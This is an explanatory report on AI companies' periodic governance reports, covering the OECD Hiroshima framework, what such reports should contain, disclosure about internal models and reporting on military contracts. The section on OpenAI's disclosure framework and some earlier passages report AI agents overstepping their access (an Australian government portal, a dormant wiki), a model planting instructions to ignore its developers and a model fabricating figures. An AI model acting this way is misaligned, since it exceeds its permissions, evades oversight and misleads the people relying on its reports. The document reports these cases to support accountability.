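# Annual public governance reports by AI companies: contents, confidentiality, and effect on safety commitments

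## What a governance report is and how it differs from other AI disclosures

A governance report is a public document in which an AI company states, on a fixed schedule, who makes its safety decisions, which safety controls it has and what has changed since the last report. Safety controls are specific measures that limit harm from a model, such as usage restrictions, monitoring systems, required pre-release tests and approval steps. Few companies use the name "governance report". Microsoft publishes a Responsible AI Transparency Report, Google a Responsible AI Progress Report and Anthropic a Public Benefit Report.

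A customer, regulator or employee may have reason to ask whether a safeguard that a company announced last year is still in place, and who could remove it. Most of what AI companies publish is of limited help, because they publish it after events such as a model release, a policy change or an AI agent getting into a system it should have stayed out of. If a safeguard lapses in a month without such an event, no document is due.

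Three features define a governance report: it covers the whole company, it appears on a schedule, and readers can compare it with the previous year's. It covers the company because one filter or approval step can serve many models, and the documentation for a single model need not describe who has authority over it. The schedule prevents the company from choosing when to disclose. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It did so when it rewrote the policy, and the rewrite also lengthened the interval to six months, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Without the rewrite, readers would have had no set date to expect the disclosure.

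Making a report comparable with last year's is the most demanding requirement for the company. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) divides it into two requirements taken from financial and sustainability reporting. Comparability means using standard topics and formats, so that readers can follow one company over time and compare it with others. Consistency means using the same methods, boundaries and categories each year. A company that keeps its headings but changes what it counts under them can meet the first requirement and fail the second. The distinction holds even though both writers have an interest here. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope has the organization as a client.

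### One safeguard, several documents

Anthropic's classifier guards illustrate what readers can and cannot learn from each kind of document. The guards are software filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, particularly for help with chemical or biological weapons.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving a package of protections that includes the classifier guards, but adds that the specifics may change. The policy therefore describes what Anthropic intends to do. It also has no fixed revision schedule. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September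 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

A system card is more factual. A company publishes it with one model to describe that model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release. If the company loosens a filter four months later, the card can stay unchanged and still accurately describe the model at launch.

Anthropic's risk reports, which argue how much risk the company's models pose and why, come closest to a governance report. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model, and each must cover every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company must also keep its practices in line with the last report or report noteworthy changes, including temporary ones. For the classifier guards, this nearly answers the first half of the question.

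However, it does so only for catastrophic risks. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and it could remove a safeguard against fraud or harassment without any duty to mention this in a risk report. It is harder still to find out who can change a safeguard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must propose any change to the framework, and the board must approve it in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the framework allows the specifics of a safeguard to change, and it doesn't specify who may switch off a given filter on a given day. A governance report is the natural place for that information.

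The table sets the governance report beside the documents that readers most often confuse with it.

| Document | Subject | What triggers it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance report | The company: who decides, which controls exist, what changed | A fixed date, usually once a year | Investors, governments, civil society, customers, staff |
| Safety framework | The company's standing policy on severe risks | A decision to adopt or revise the policy | Governments, safety researchers, staff |
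| System card | One model's abilities, tests and safeguards | The model's release | Researchers, customers |
| Statutory transparency report | One frontier model, with contents that state law prescribes | The model's release | Regulators, the public |
| Risk report | The level of risk from the company's models, with the reasoning | A recurring interval; every three to six months at Anthropic | Safety researchers, outside reviewers, the board |
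| Incident report | One event that caused harm or could have | Discovery of the event | The affected organisation, governments |
| Threat intelligence report | Misuse by outsiders that the company found and disrupted | An accumulation of cases | Governments, security teams, other developers |

Incident reports are more urgent than the other disclosures. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, by an email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company accepted it should have been much faster. A yearly governance report would come too late to warn the victim of such a breach, but it could show whether the company had made the repairs it promised.

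Threat intelligence reports describe the people who misuse a model. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, Anthropic's September 2026 report included a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Such cases help other companies spot the same customers and methods, but they reveal little about who inside Anthropic can change a control.

The term "transparency report" refers to different kinds of documents. Google uses it for a publication about matters such as government requests and content removals. In the American state laws, it means a report on one model, while Microsoft uses it for a report on its entire AI programme. A report's subject and what prompts its publication are therefore better guides to its type than its title.

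### Where the periodic report came from

Technology companies were publishing regular reports before they had much AI to cover. In 2010 Google began publishing counts of government requests to hand over user data or take down content. Its list of reports includes both subjects, along with a *2019 AI Principles Progress Report* and that year's environmental, diversity and supply-chain reports. Request counts suit periodic reporting because they are easy to compare from one half-year to the next. Approval steps and lines of authority are much harder to compare.

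Sustainability reporting had already faced that difficulty, because a company's record on human rights or its suppliers doesn't reduce to one figure either. Its main contribution is a test of what to include, under which information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users. Allison-Hope and Wallace draw the awkward conclusion that what counts as material depends on the reader. Scores on technical benchmarks may help a researcher but mean little to an investor, who would rather know which executive and board members are accountable for risk.

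The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the American government in 2023 tied reporting to model releases, as system cards do, rather than to a yearly schedule. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new model release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The commitment applied only to models more powerful overall than the best the company had already produced. A company that released no such model in a given year did not have to publish a report, even if its existing safeguards had changed.

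The Hiroshima AI Process introduced a recurring, company-wide reporting format. The G7 countries began the process in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and it produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to find a way to monitor who followed the code. The result was a common questionnaire, which the OECD opened on 7 February 2025. The first round produced 25 reports, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the early participants.

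A common questionnaire allows some comparison between companies, which is harder when each company chooses its own headings. The OECD concluded from the first round of responses that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially in assessing society-wide risks, and that tools for marking AI-generated content remained limited outside some large firms.

Comparison over time is weaker because the questionnaire changed in the second year, which makes it harder to set a company's 2026 answers against those of 2025. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which has a simpler structure for small firms, treats model developers, application developers and deployers separately, and covers AI agents. The revisions are sensible, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) mentions that the company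 contributed to the task force behind it.

The framework's timetable is also loose, since the OECD invites annual updates but does not require them. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each have one report dated 15 April 2025 and another dated 2 October 2026, a gap of seventeen and a half months. The OECD may have caused part of that gap, since it published 31 reports on that October day and assigns Anthropic's to the second quarter. As of 19 November 2026, the OECD's public listing contained 35 reports for 2026, including reports from at least 15 of the 25 first-round reporters. Amazon, which reported in October 2025 and pledged in May to use the new version, had no 2026 report there under its name.

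That is a decent submission rate for a voluntary scheme, but a Hiroshima report is the company's own account in a shared format. The OECD states that it does not review, screen or verify submissions before publication. It also instructs companies to leave out confidential information, so a report cannot include the terms of a confidential customer contract.

### The company reports that exist in late 2026

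Besides these submissions, three large AI developers publish company-wide reports, and Microsoft's fits the definition best. Microsoft dates its *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) to 1 September 2026 and calls it the third annual edition, following the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The 2026 report covers the development, release and internal use of AI across the company. From July 2025 through June 2026, it counts more than 450 reviews of uses Microsoft classes as sensitive and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, which readers can compare with next year's figures. It also describes changes to Microsoft's rules, including a rebuilt Responsible AI Standard (the company's internal requirements) and an update of its framework for frontier models to address loss of control.

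Even here, consistency is a problem. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) uses the July-to-June year for its review counts but calendar 2025 for red-team operations (more than 100 exercises in which staff attack the company's own systems) and submissions to its security response centre (over 11,000). Readers can work with either period, but they will have trouble comparing editions if the next one moves a figure from one period to the other without a note.

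Google's latest edition appeared in February 2026. Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, present it as the newest in a series and describe oversight that runs from early research to monitoring after launch. They don't say how often the report will appear or when the next one is due. Google may well continue to publish yearly, but a late or missing 2027 edition would not breach a stated deadline.

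In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company will publish the report annually, a promise that Google's announcement doesn't make. Amodei posted the foreword on 21 October 2026, according to Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. The report measures progress against the company's charter, but readers can't judge whether its editions are comparable until the 2027 report is published.

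### Two purposes

People ask for governance reports for two different reasons. One is to help outsiders, such as investors, officials and customers, make better decisions. The other is to make it harder for companies to drop their promises, on the theory that a company will hesitate to remove a safeguard if it must soon explain the removal in public.

Anthropic relies on the second theory in its framework. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and hopes that grading itself publicly will act as a "forcing function" for work that competes with commercial priorities. The goals are not hard commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the consequence Anthropic gives for missing them is that it would "reflect poorly" on the company. Evidence is needed to show whether that is enough to protect a control when it becomes expensive.

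A company can also serve the first purpose, informing readers, without serving the second, keeping its safety controls in place. Anthropic's earlier framework committed it to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In the introduction to the current framework, Anthropic explains that it has changed this commitment and why, and states that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Readers learn from that passage that the earlier promise no longer binds the company. The reverse can also happen, since having to write the report may keep managers from dropping a control even if hardly anyone outside the company reads it. Evidence for the first purpose therefore has to show that readers learn something true and useful, while evidence for the second has to show that controls last longer with a reporting deadline than they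 would without one.

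## Choosing what the report should contain

Whichever of these purposes a company has, it must first decide whom it is writing for. Allison-Hope and Wallace identify four audiences: investors, who decide where to put their capital; governments, which make and enforce rules; civil society groups, which campaign for the people a technology affects; and safety researchers, who choose which problems to work on. The two writers don't expect one report to satisfy all four. Some readers are interested in a model, some in the system built around it and some in the company.

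Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) rates how useful eight kinds of document are to six audiences. It considers civil society and labour groups the main readers of voluntary AI reports. By its ratings, investors, business customers and safety researchers also use these reports often, while regulators and insurers get less from them. The ratings are general, and an official might well find a report more useful if it listed controls one by one.

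Several of these readers need to decide whether to rely on a safety control, so that decision is a useful starting point. A company that writes the report to inform that decision can leave out most benchmark scores and the history of its ethics programme.

The materiality test then determines which facts go in. There are two versions: financial materiality covers what would influence investors and lenders, while impact materiality covers effects on people, society and the environment. If a harassment filter works badly in a language few paying customers use, the fault could matter a great deal to the people harassed without visibly affecting revenue, so a company using only the financial test could leave it out. The International Sustainability Standards Board uses the financial test, the Global Reporting Initiative uses the impact test, and the European Union's standards use both. According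 to Partnership on AI, none of them has a dedicated AI topic, so a company has to choose a test and should tell readers which one it chose.

Partnership on AI also advises companies to ignore any item in a standard that would yield immaterial information, because important information can be hard to find in a long disclosure. This is good advice for most topics, but it has a weakness for safety controls: the managers who loosened a filter may also judge whether the change was material. A complete inventory of safety controls reduces their discretion, because readers can notice when an item from last year's list is missing. The inventory can go in an annex to keep the main text short.

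This also suggests what to count: each line should describe one control, which may outlast every model it protects.

Allison-Hope and Wallace want a predictable schedule that makes information available when people make their decisions. An annual report suits investors and boards but is too infrequent for models that staff use inside the company. For those models, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report at least every 90 days. A company could publish a complete report each year and shorter updates on internal models each quarter.

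The reporting period should also end before the company publishes its report. The OECD's page for OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists the second quarter as the reporting period, but the report was published only two weeks into that quarter. The listed period may be just a cataloguing label, but it leaves readers unsure which months the answers describe.

### The contents, item by item

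The report should first state which role can weaken, suspend or remove each control, and who can overrule that person. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards. These recommendations can be rejected, so a governance report should name the role that can reject them and count the rejections that year. Who can overrule a decision also matters at Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit explains in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Trustees who objected to the removal of a filter would have to work through the board.

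All this can fit in a table of roles and powers. Partnership on AI warns that readers are unlikely to find long descriptions of internal structures material, and it suggests more specific questions about board oversight: which director is responsible for AI, what expertise that director has, what information reaches the board, how serious a problem must be to go to the board, and whether the board signs off the results of risk assessments. Almost any company can truthfully claim that its board oversees AI risk, so readers would learn still more from a count of the decisions that the board changed or sent back.

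Next, the report should list every control the company uses. This goes further than Partnership on AI, which asks only for policies, commitments and actions. Each entry needs to specify where the control applies, because "we filter harmful requests" can be true of a public chatbot and false of the same model when businesses reach it through a developer interface.

A report should describe how a company's controls were tested as well as the controls themselves. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, David Rein, who works for the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A list of the controls would have been accurate but would not have revealed those vulnerabilities. Readers also need to know who ran each test, when, and what counted as a pass.

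The useful facts about an incident are which control failed, what repair the company promised and whether it has made that repair. However, Charnock and colleagues cite a concern from METR that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, since they would have to disclose what they found. A company can partly offset this by printing the number of tests and reviews next to the number of problems, so readers can see how much searching lay behind a low count.

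The report should list exceptions to safety controls, which are easy to overlook because the control itself stays in force. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a very large gap in one control's coverage. An entry for such a gap should give the filter, the group of users, the dates, the number of conversations and the person who approved it, or state that nobody did. The list should also include contract exceptions, which loosen the published rules for one customer, even if the company can't name the customer.

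Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists three reporting channels for staff: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An annual report could add how many concerns staff raised through each channel, how many led to a change and how many remain open. An increase might mean more problems or more trust in the channel, so the figure needs an explanation. Partnership on AI similarly advises that numbers often become material only in combination with context.

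The last item is a changelog that gives the old and new wording of each change since the previous edition. One of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons risk used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic assesses that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only the new wording and the result would miss how much the result depends on the revision.

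In its draft, Partnership on AI suggests that companies disclose what percentage of their revenue comes from high-risk uses, such as defence, policing and critical infrastructure, and whether they restrict uses beyond what regulations require. This would be a good addition because it gives readers some idea of the commercial pressure to loosen a control before the company does so. Legally required items can go in the same report if the company labels them as such.

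### Turning a general claim into an entry

A company can write "we maintain robust safeguards" every year, regardless of how its safeguards have changed. The example entry below instead gives facts that a reader can check again a year later. The company, the filter and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SC-014 |
| Control | Filter that screens requests and answers for help with biological weapons |
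| Scope | All public models, in the app and through the developer interface; not the internal coding assistant |
| Responsible officer | Head of Safeguards; only the Chief Risk Officer can approve switching the filter off |
| Status on 31 December 2026 | In force; off for nine hours on 3 March after a faulty update (incident IN-22); two exceptions open |
| Last tested | 14 November 2026, by an outside team |
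| Result | Blocked 1,164 of 1,200 attacks (97%); missed its target of 98%; retest due February 2027 |
| Change since last year | On 2 June the company removed the filter from the internal coding assistant. The test grew from 800 attacks to 1,200. On the original 800, the filter blocked 788 (98.5%), against 792 (99%) in 2025 |

The identifier stays the same if the company renames the control. If the company retires the filter, the next edition still lists SC-014, with the date and reason for its retirement, and the company doesn't reuse the number. The report identifies the officer by role because people change jobs.

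The last two rows show why consistent methods matter. The headline result fell from 99% to 97%, but the result for attacks used in both years fell by only half a percentage point. Most of the fall comes from the 400 new attacks, of which the filter blocked 376, or 94%. A company that published only the headline result would overstate how much the filter had deteriorated, while one that published only the result for the old attacks would hide its weakness against new ones.

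The company should consider whether an entry could help an attacker. The success rate reveals little about how to get past the filter, but the 36 successful attacks would reveal a lot, so the company should share them only with an outside reviewer.

### Models used inside the company

AI developers use their own models to write code, generate training data, evaluate other models and do research. A governance report needs to cover these uses separately, because a model can do consequential work inside a company before it has a system card, or without ever getting one. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one whose work materially shapes the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. The first definition is broader, since it also covers a public model that staff use to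 help train the next one.

The paper sorts the information into four categories and considers what could go wrong if a company published it.

| Category | Example disclosures | Risks of publishing | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research ability; share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn about research strategy or a coming model, and may speed up in response | Tell auditors and regulators first and publish after a short delay; summarise computing figures |
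| Usage | Tasks; how long models run without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Rivals learn about proprietary methods; high autonomy attracts public or regulatory scrutiny | Publish a high-level summary; give details to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, logging and human approval; attempts to defeat the safeguards; results of misalignment tests | Attackers or misaligned models learn where the safeguards are weak; poor results damage the company's reputation | Publish redacted accounts; share sensitive documents through secure channels |
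| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules | The company exposes poor processes, or avoids looking for them; rivals cite its weak rules to excuse their own | Publish a summary; let third parties review the details in confidence |

The remedies address concerns about trade secrets better than concerns about embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't prevent a regulator from finding the underlying practice inadequate, but argue that companies still benefit from finding weaknesses early. This argument is plausible over several years, but less convincing for a manager who has to approve the disclosure this quarter.

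Readers also learn less if a company moves every sensitive detail into a confidential channel and publishes only a high-level summary. The public may end up with something close to "we maintain robust safeguards" again. Facts that are specific but not sensitive are better candidates for publication. For example, Anthropic disclosed a 24-hour period of alignment stress tests before wide internal use of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Readers can ask whether the company kept to that period for the next model, and an attacker gains almost nothing from the disclosure.

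For companies that won't answer every question, the paper picks out four disclosures that offer substantial benefit at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- which safety mitigations apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

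The last is probably the most useful for comparison over time, because it is a single figure that bears directly on human control. If it fell from 80% to 30% in a year, readers would know what to ask about. Benchmark scores lose their usefulness sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the tests they recommend may be close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for the results to show further progress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had reached that point by September 2026.

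### Anthropic's first Public Benefit Report

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public's benefit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) takes stock of what it is doing to meet the second half of that duty. It has five pillars, each of which describes a desirable state of the world:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
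2. AI safety is a universal practice, with law behind it.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

The pillars describe what the company hopes to achieve, but they are hard to use for comparing one year with the next. Whether democracies keep their lead in AI, which is part of the third pillar, depends on many governments and companies. Readers couldn't tell how much Anthropic had contributed to any improvement by 2027, and Anthropic might have kept every promise even if the situation had worsened. The first two pillars are closest to the contents list above, but a reader who wants to follow the company's conduct still needs to find the controls, tests and changes under each goal.

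Experts cited in Boston 25 News's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say that Anthropic's governance arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. If a company chose its measures before then and kept them, readers would have a way to see the result of that test.

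The report deserves credit for disclosing shortcomings. Davis quotes the end of the section on the first pillar, where Anthropic admits that safeguards against attackers also obstruct defenders and researchers. Anthropic's programmes for verifying legitimate users in biology and cybersecurity can take days or weeks to review an application, and they aren't yet available on every plan or platform. Anthropic has reduced false alarms, but "many legitimate researchers still encounter blocks".

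That is a useful admission about a drawback of safety controls that companies have little reason to publicize. But the passage is a weak baseline for 2027, because "many" doesn't specify how many researchers were blocked and "days or weeks" doesn't specify a typical wait. Anthropic could write next year that it had shortened the queue, and readers would have no earlier figure to check the claim against. It could fix this by reporting the number of applications received, the median time to a decision, and the share of blocked requests that reviewers later judged legitimate.

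Commentary from the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can be more useful than the company's own assessment, since NDTV Profit describes them as having no financial interest in the company. How useful it is depends on how specific the trustees are. The trust can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but The Next Web reported that, as of September 2026, it had not done so. There may be good reasons for that, and explaining them would help readers more than expressing general confidence. The trustees could also list what they asked management for during the year and what they received, so that readers could follow up each item in the next edition.

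### Annual and event-driven reports

OpenAI took a different approach to disclosure, in which an event prompts each report. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. Misalignment here means a model acting against what its developers or users intended, for instance by taking unauthorised actions, evading oversight or concealing information.

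The framework fills a gap exposed by an earlier case. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation described in Global News's *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Existing rules put little pressure on the company to disclose it. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident didn't fit cleanly into either category, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

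OpenAI has now set a much lower threshold for disclosure. The Standard reports that an incident need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern to qualify, and that the framework applies from development through to public use. The company intends to favour disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain, according to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards*.

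*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review and place on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally involve complex cases and third parties, take longer. The company may issue an early notice, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them.

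The first six cases contain more detail than a yearly summary would have room for. One unreleased model added instructions to itself when summarising its earlier work, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. Another model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and then made up the earnings figures it had failed to find. Researchers at other companies can look for the same behaviour in their own models, and waiting for an annual report would delay them by months.

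However, event-driven reports can't show how common a problem is. Global News notes that OpenAI cautions that its six cases are individual instances, not a comprehensive account. If OpenAI publishes twelve cases next year, the increase could be because its models got worse, its staff got better at spotting trouble, or reviewers approved more cases for release. An annual report could separate these explanations by giving the number of cases that employees flagged, the number on each track, the number that reviewers declined to publish, and the outcome of each appeal. For scale, it could also include how much of the models' activity the company had monitored.

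Deadlines are another reason to have both. The six- and twelve-day limits apply to the simpler cases, while cases that affect outsiders will often go to the track with no stated limit. The breach of the Australian health portal would probably have gone to that track. Cases can also come out late. The earliest of the six dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. A fixed annual date would at least oblige the company to list every case still under investigation, with the date staff first flagged it.

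Another weakness is that OpenAI judges its own cases. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs more investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and appeals stay inside the company. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, the number of cases it declined to publish is one of the few figures that would let outsiders judge how reviewers use their discretion.

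For internal models, Charnock and colleagues combine the two approaches. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of a model changed significantly. Their definition of a significant change draws on a proposal from Delaney and colleagues, under which a company would update its report when something invalidated its published safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. The length of the update would depend on how much capability or risk had increased, so after a quarter with little change the company could mostly reaffirm the previous report. New uses on sensitive tasks would still need an entry, even if the company thought the existing safety case covered them.

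One drawback, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that changes may come so often that companies rush their reports or file poor ones. Short event reports with stable identifiers would reduce the work. The annual edition could then list those identifiers, give the totals and state which repairs the company had finished.

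## Reporting on confidential contracts without revealing them

Contract exceptions are harder to report than filters or tests, because the customer who received the exception usually has a say in what becomes public. In 2026, a dispute between AI companies and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave outsiders an unusually close look at this problem.

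### The dispute over military contracts

In July 2025 the department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The department later wanted Anthropic to allow use of its Claude models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic restricted two military uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It did so through both its contract terms and safeguards built into the models, according to Fortune (2026).

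On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up either restriction. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He also wrote that the department had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk" and use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the safeguards. In March the department applied the label and banned Anthropic's services from government use. A federal judge overturned that decision in August.

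Anthropic published its position but not its contract. The blogger thezvi, drawing on public and private sources for *A Tale of Three Contracts*, found no published wording from the original contract, presumably because Anthropic needed the department's permission to share it. Anthropic had software that could refuse or flag military users' requests, and its engineers could monitor them. But thezvi couldn't establish whether the contract guaranteed these protections or the department merely tolerated them. If they were only tolerated, a later defence secretary could end them without breaking any promise.

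OpenAI disclosed more about its deal with the department, which it reached on 27 February. The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also quoted two paragraphs of the contract, which were narrower than the red lines. They permitted "all lawful purposes" and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no law, regulation or policy required human control, the clause would not forbid this use. As further protection, OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own filters and involve security-cleared staff. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself.

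The published wording soon changed. OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal and some users cancelled their accounts, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then asked a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to rework the contract, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The original text had prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced two more clauses. One prohibits intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other records the department's understanding that the ban covers deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Dario Amodei had warned about the purchase of such data four days earlier.

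The new clauses were an improvement, but critics doubted that they closed the gap. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the condition that surveillance be "intentional" an easy way out. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the department would count compiling dossiers on citizens from purchased data as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but that doesn't affect whether his objection about definitions is valid.

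OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. Neither of the two new clauses contains that promise. OpenAI says on its page that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, whereas Altman's post mentioned a modification to the existing contract. Readers would need the full contract to know which was correct and whether the affirmation was binding. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told an X user that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

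### What the records lawsuit revealed

The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, the American public-records law. On 8 September 2026, it reported that the government had released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to exchange information with the department, including briefings on their models' performance and feedback on its AI strategy. The department had also added deliverables to the contracts over time, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

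A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but the only contract for classified networks in the release was OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The difference therefore does not show that OpenAI negotiated more oversight than Google or xAI. Nor is it clear from the heading whether the redacted text gives OpenAI more or less power to check military use.

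The most contested discovery was a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the phrase appears in an updated contract labelled P00003. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. In February, OpenAI had assured the public that it was not providing the Pentagon with models with their "guardrails off".

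OpenAI replied that the signed version did not contain the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the department had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. A department representative later said that no active contract contains the phrase, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI that doesn't like saying no*.

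Other evidence suggests that the document with the disputed phrase was the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A separate form, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the executed contract, but withdrew that confirmation hours later. The signed form could fit either account if the draft and the final text had the same version number. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the relevant page of the final contract or letting an independent person read it, but it has not published the full contract.

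Public-records laws are therefore a weak substitute for company reporting. The Intercept had to sue for documents about deals signed more than a year earlier, and it still couldn't be sure which version it had. A records request would not work for a contract between an AI company and a bank or a drug manufacturer, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only records held by federal agencies.

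### Which facts belong to whom

A governance report can withhold the confidential parts of a contract without treating the whole contract as secret, as companies sometimes do. Facts about the customer and its operations may need protection, but the report can still describe the company's own rules and how it decides to make exceptions to them, because those are facts about the company.

| Subject | Usually protected | The company's own to report |
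|---|---|---|
| Money | The price one customer pays | Revenue from all government customers together |
| Customer | Identity, unless already public | Which kinds of customer can get an exception |
| Use | Classified missions, data and targets | Which published rules an exception may loosen and which it may not |
| Technology | Trade secrets and detailed filter settings | Whether the company keeps control of the filters, and which role can change them |
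| Decision | Legal advice and negotiating positions | Who may grant an exception, who can overrule that person and how many exceptions exist |

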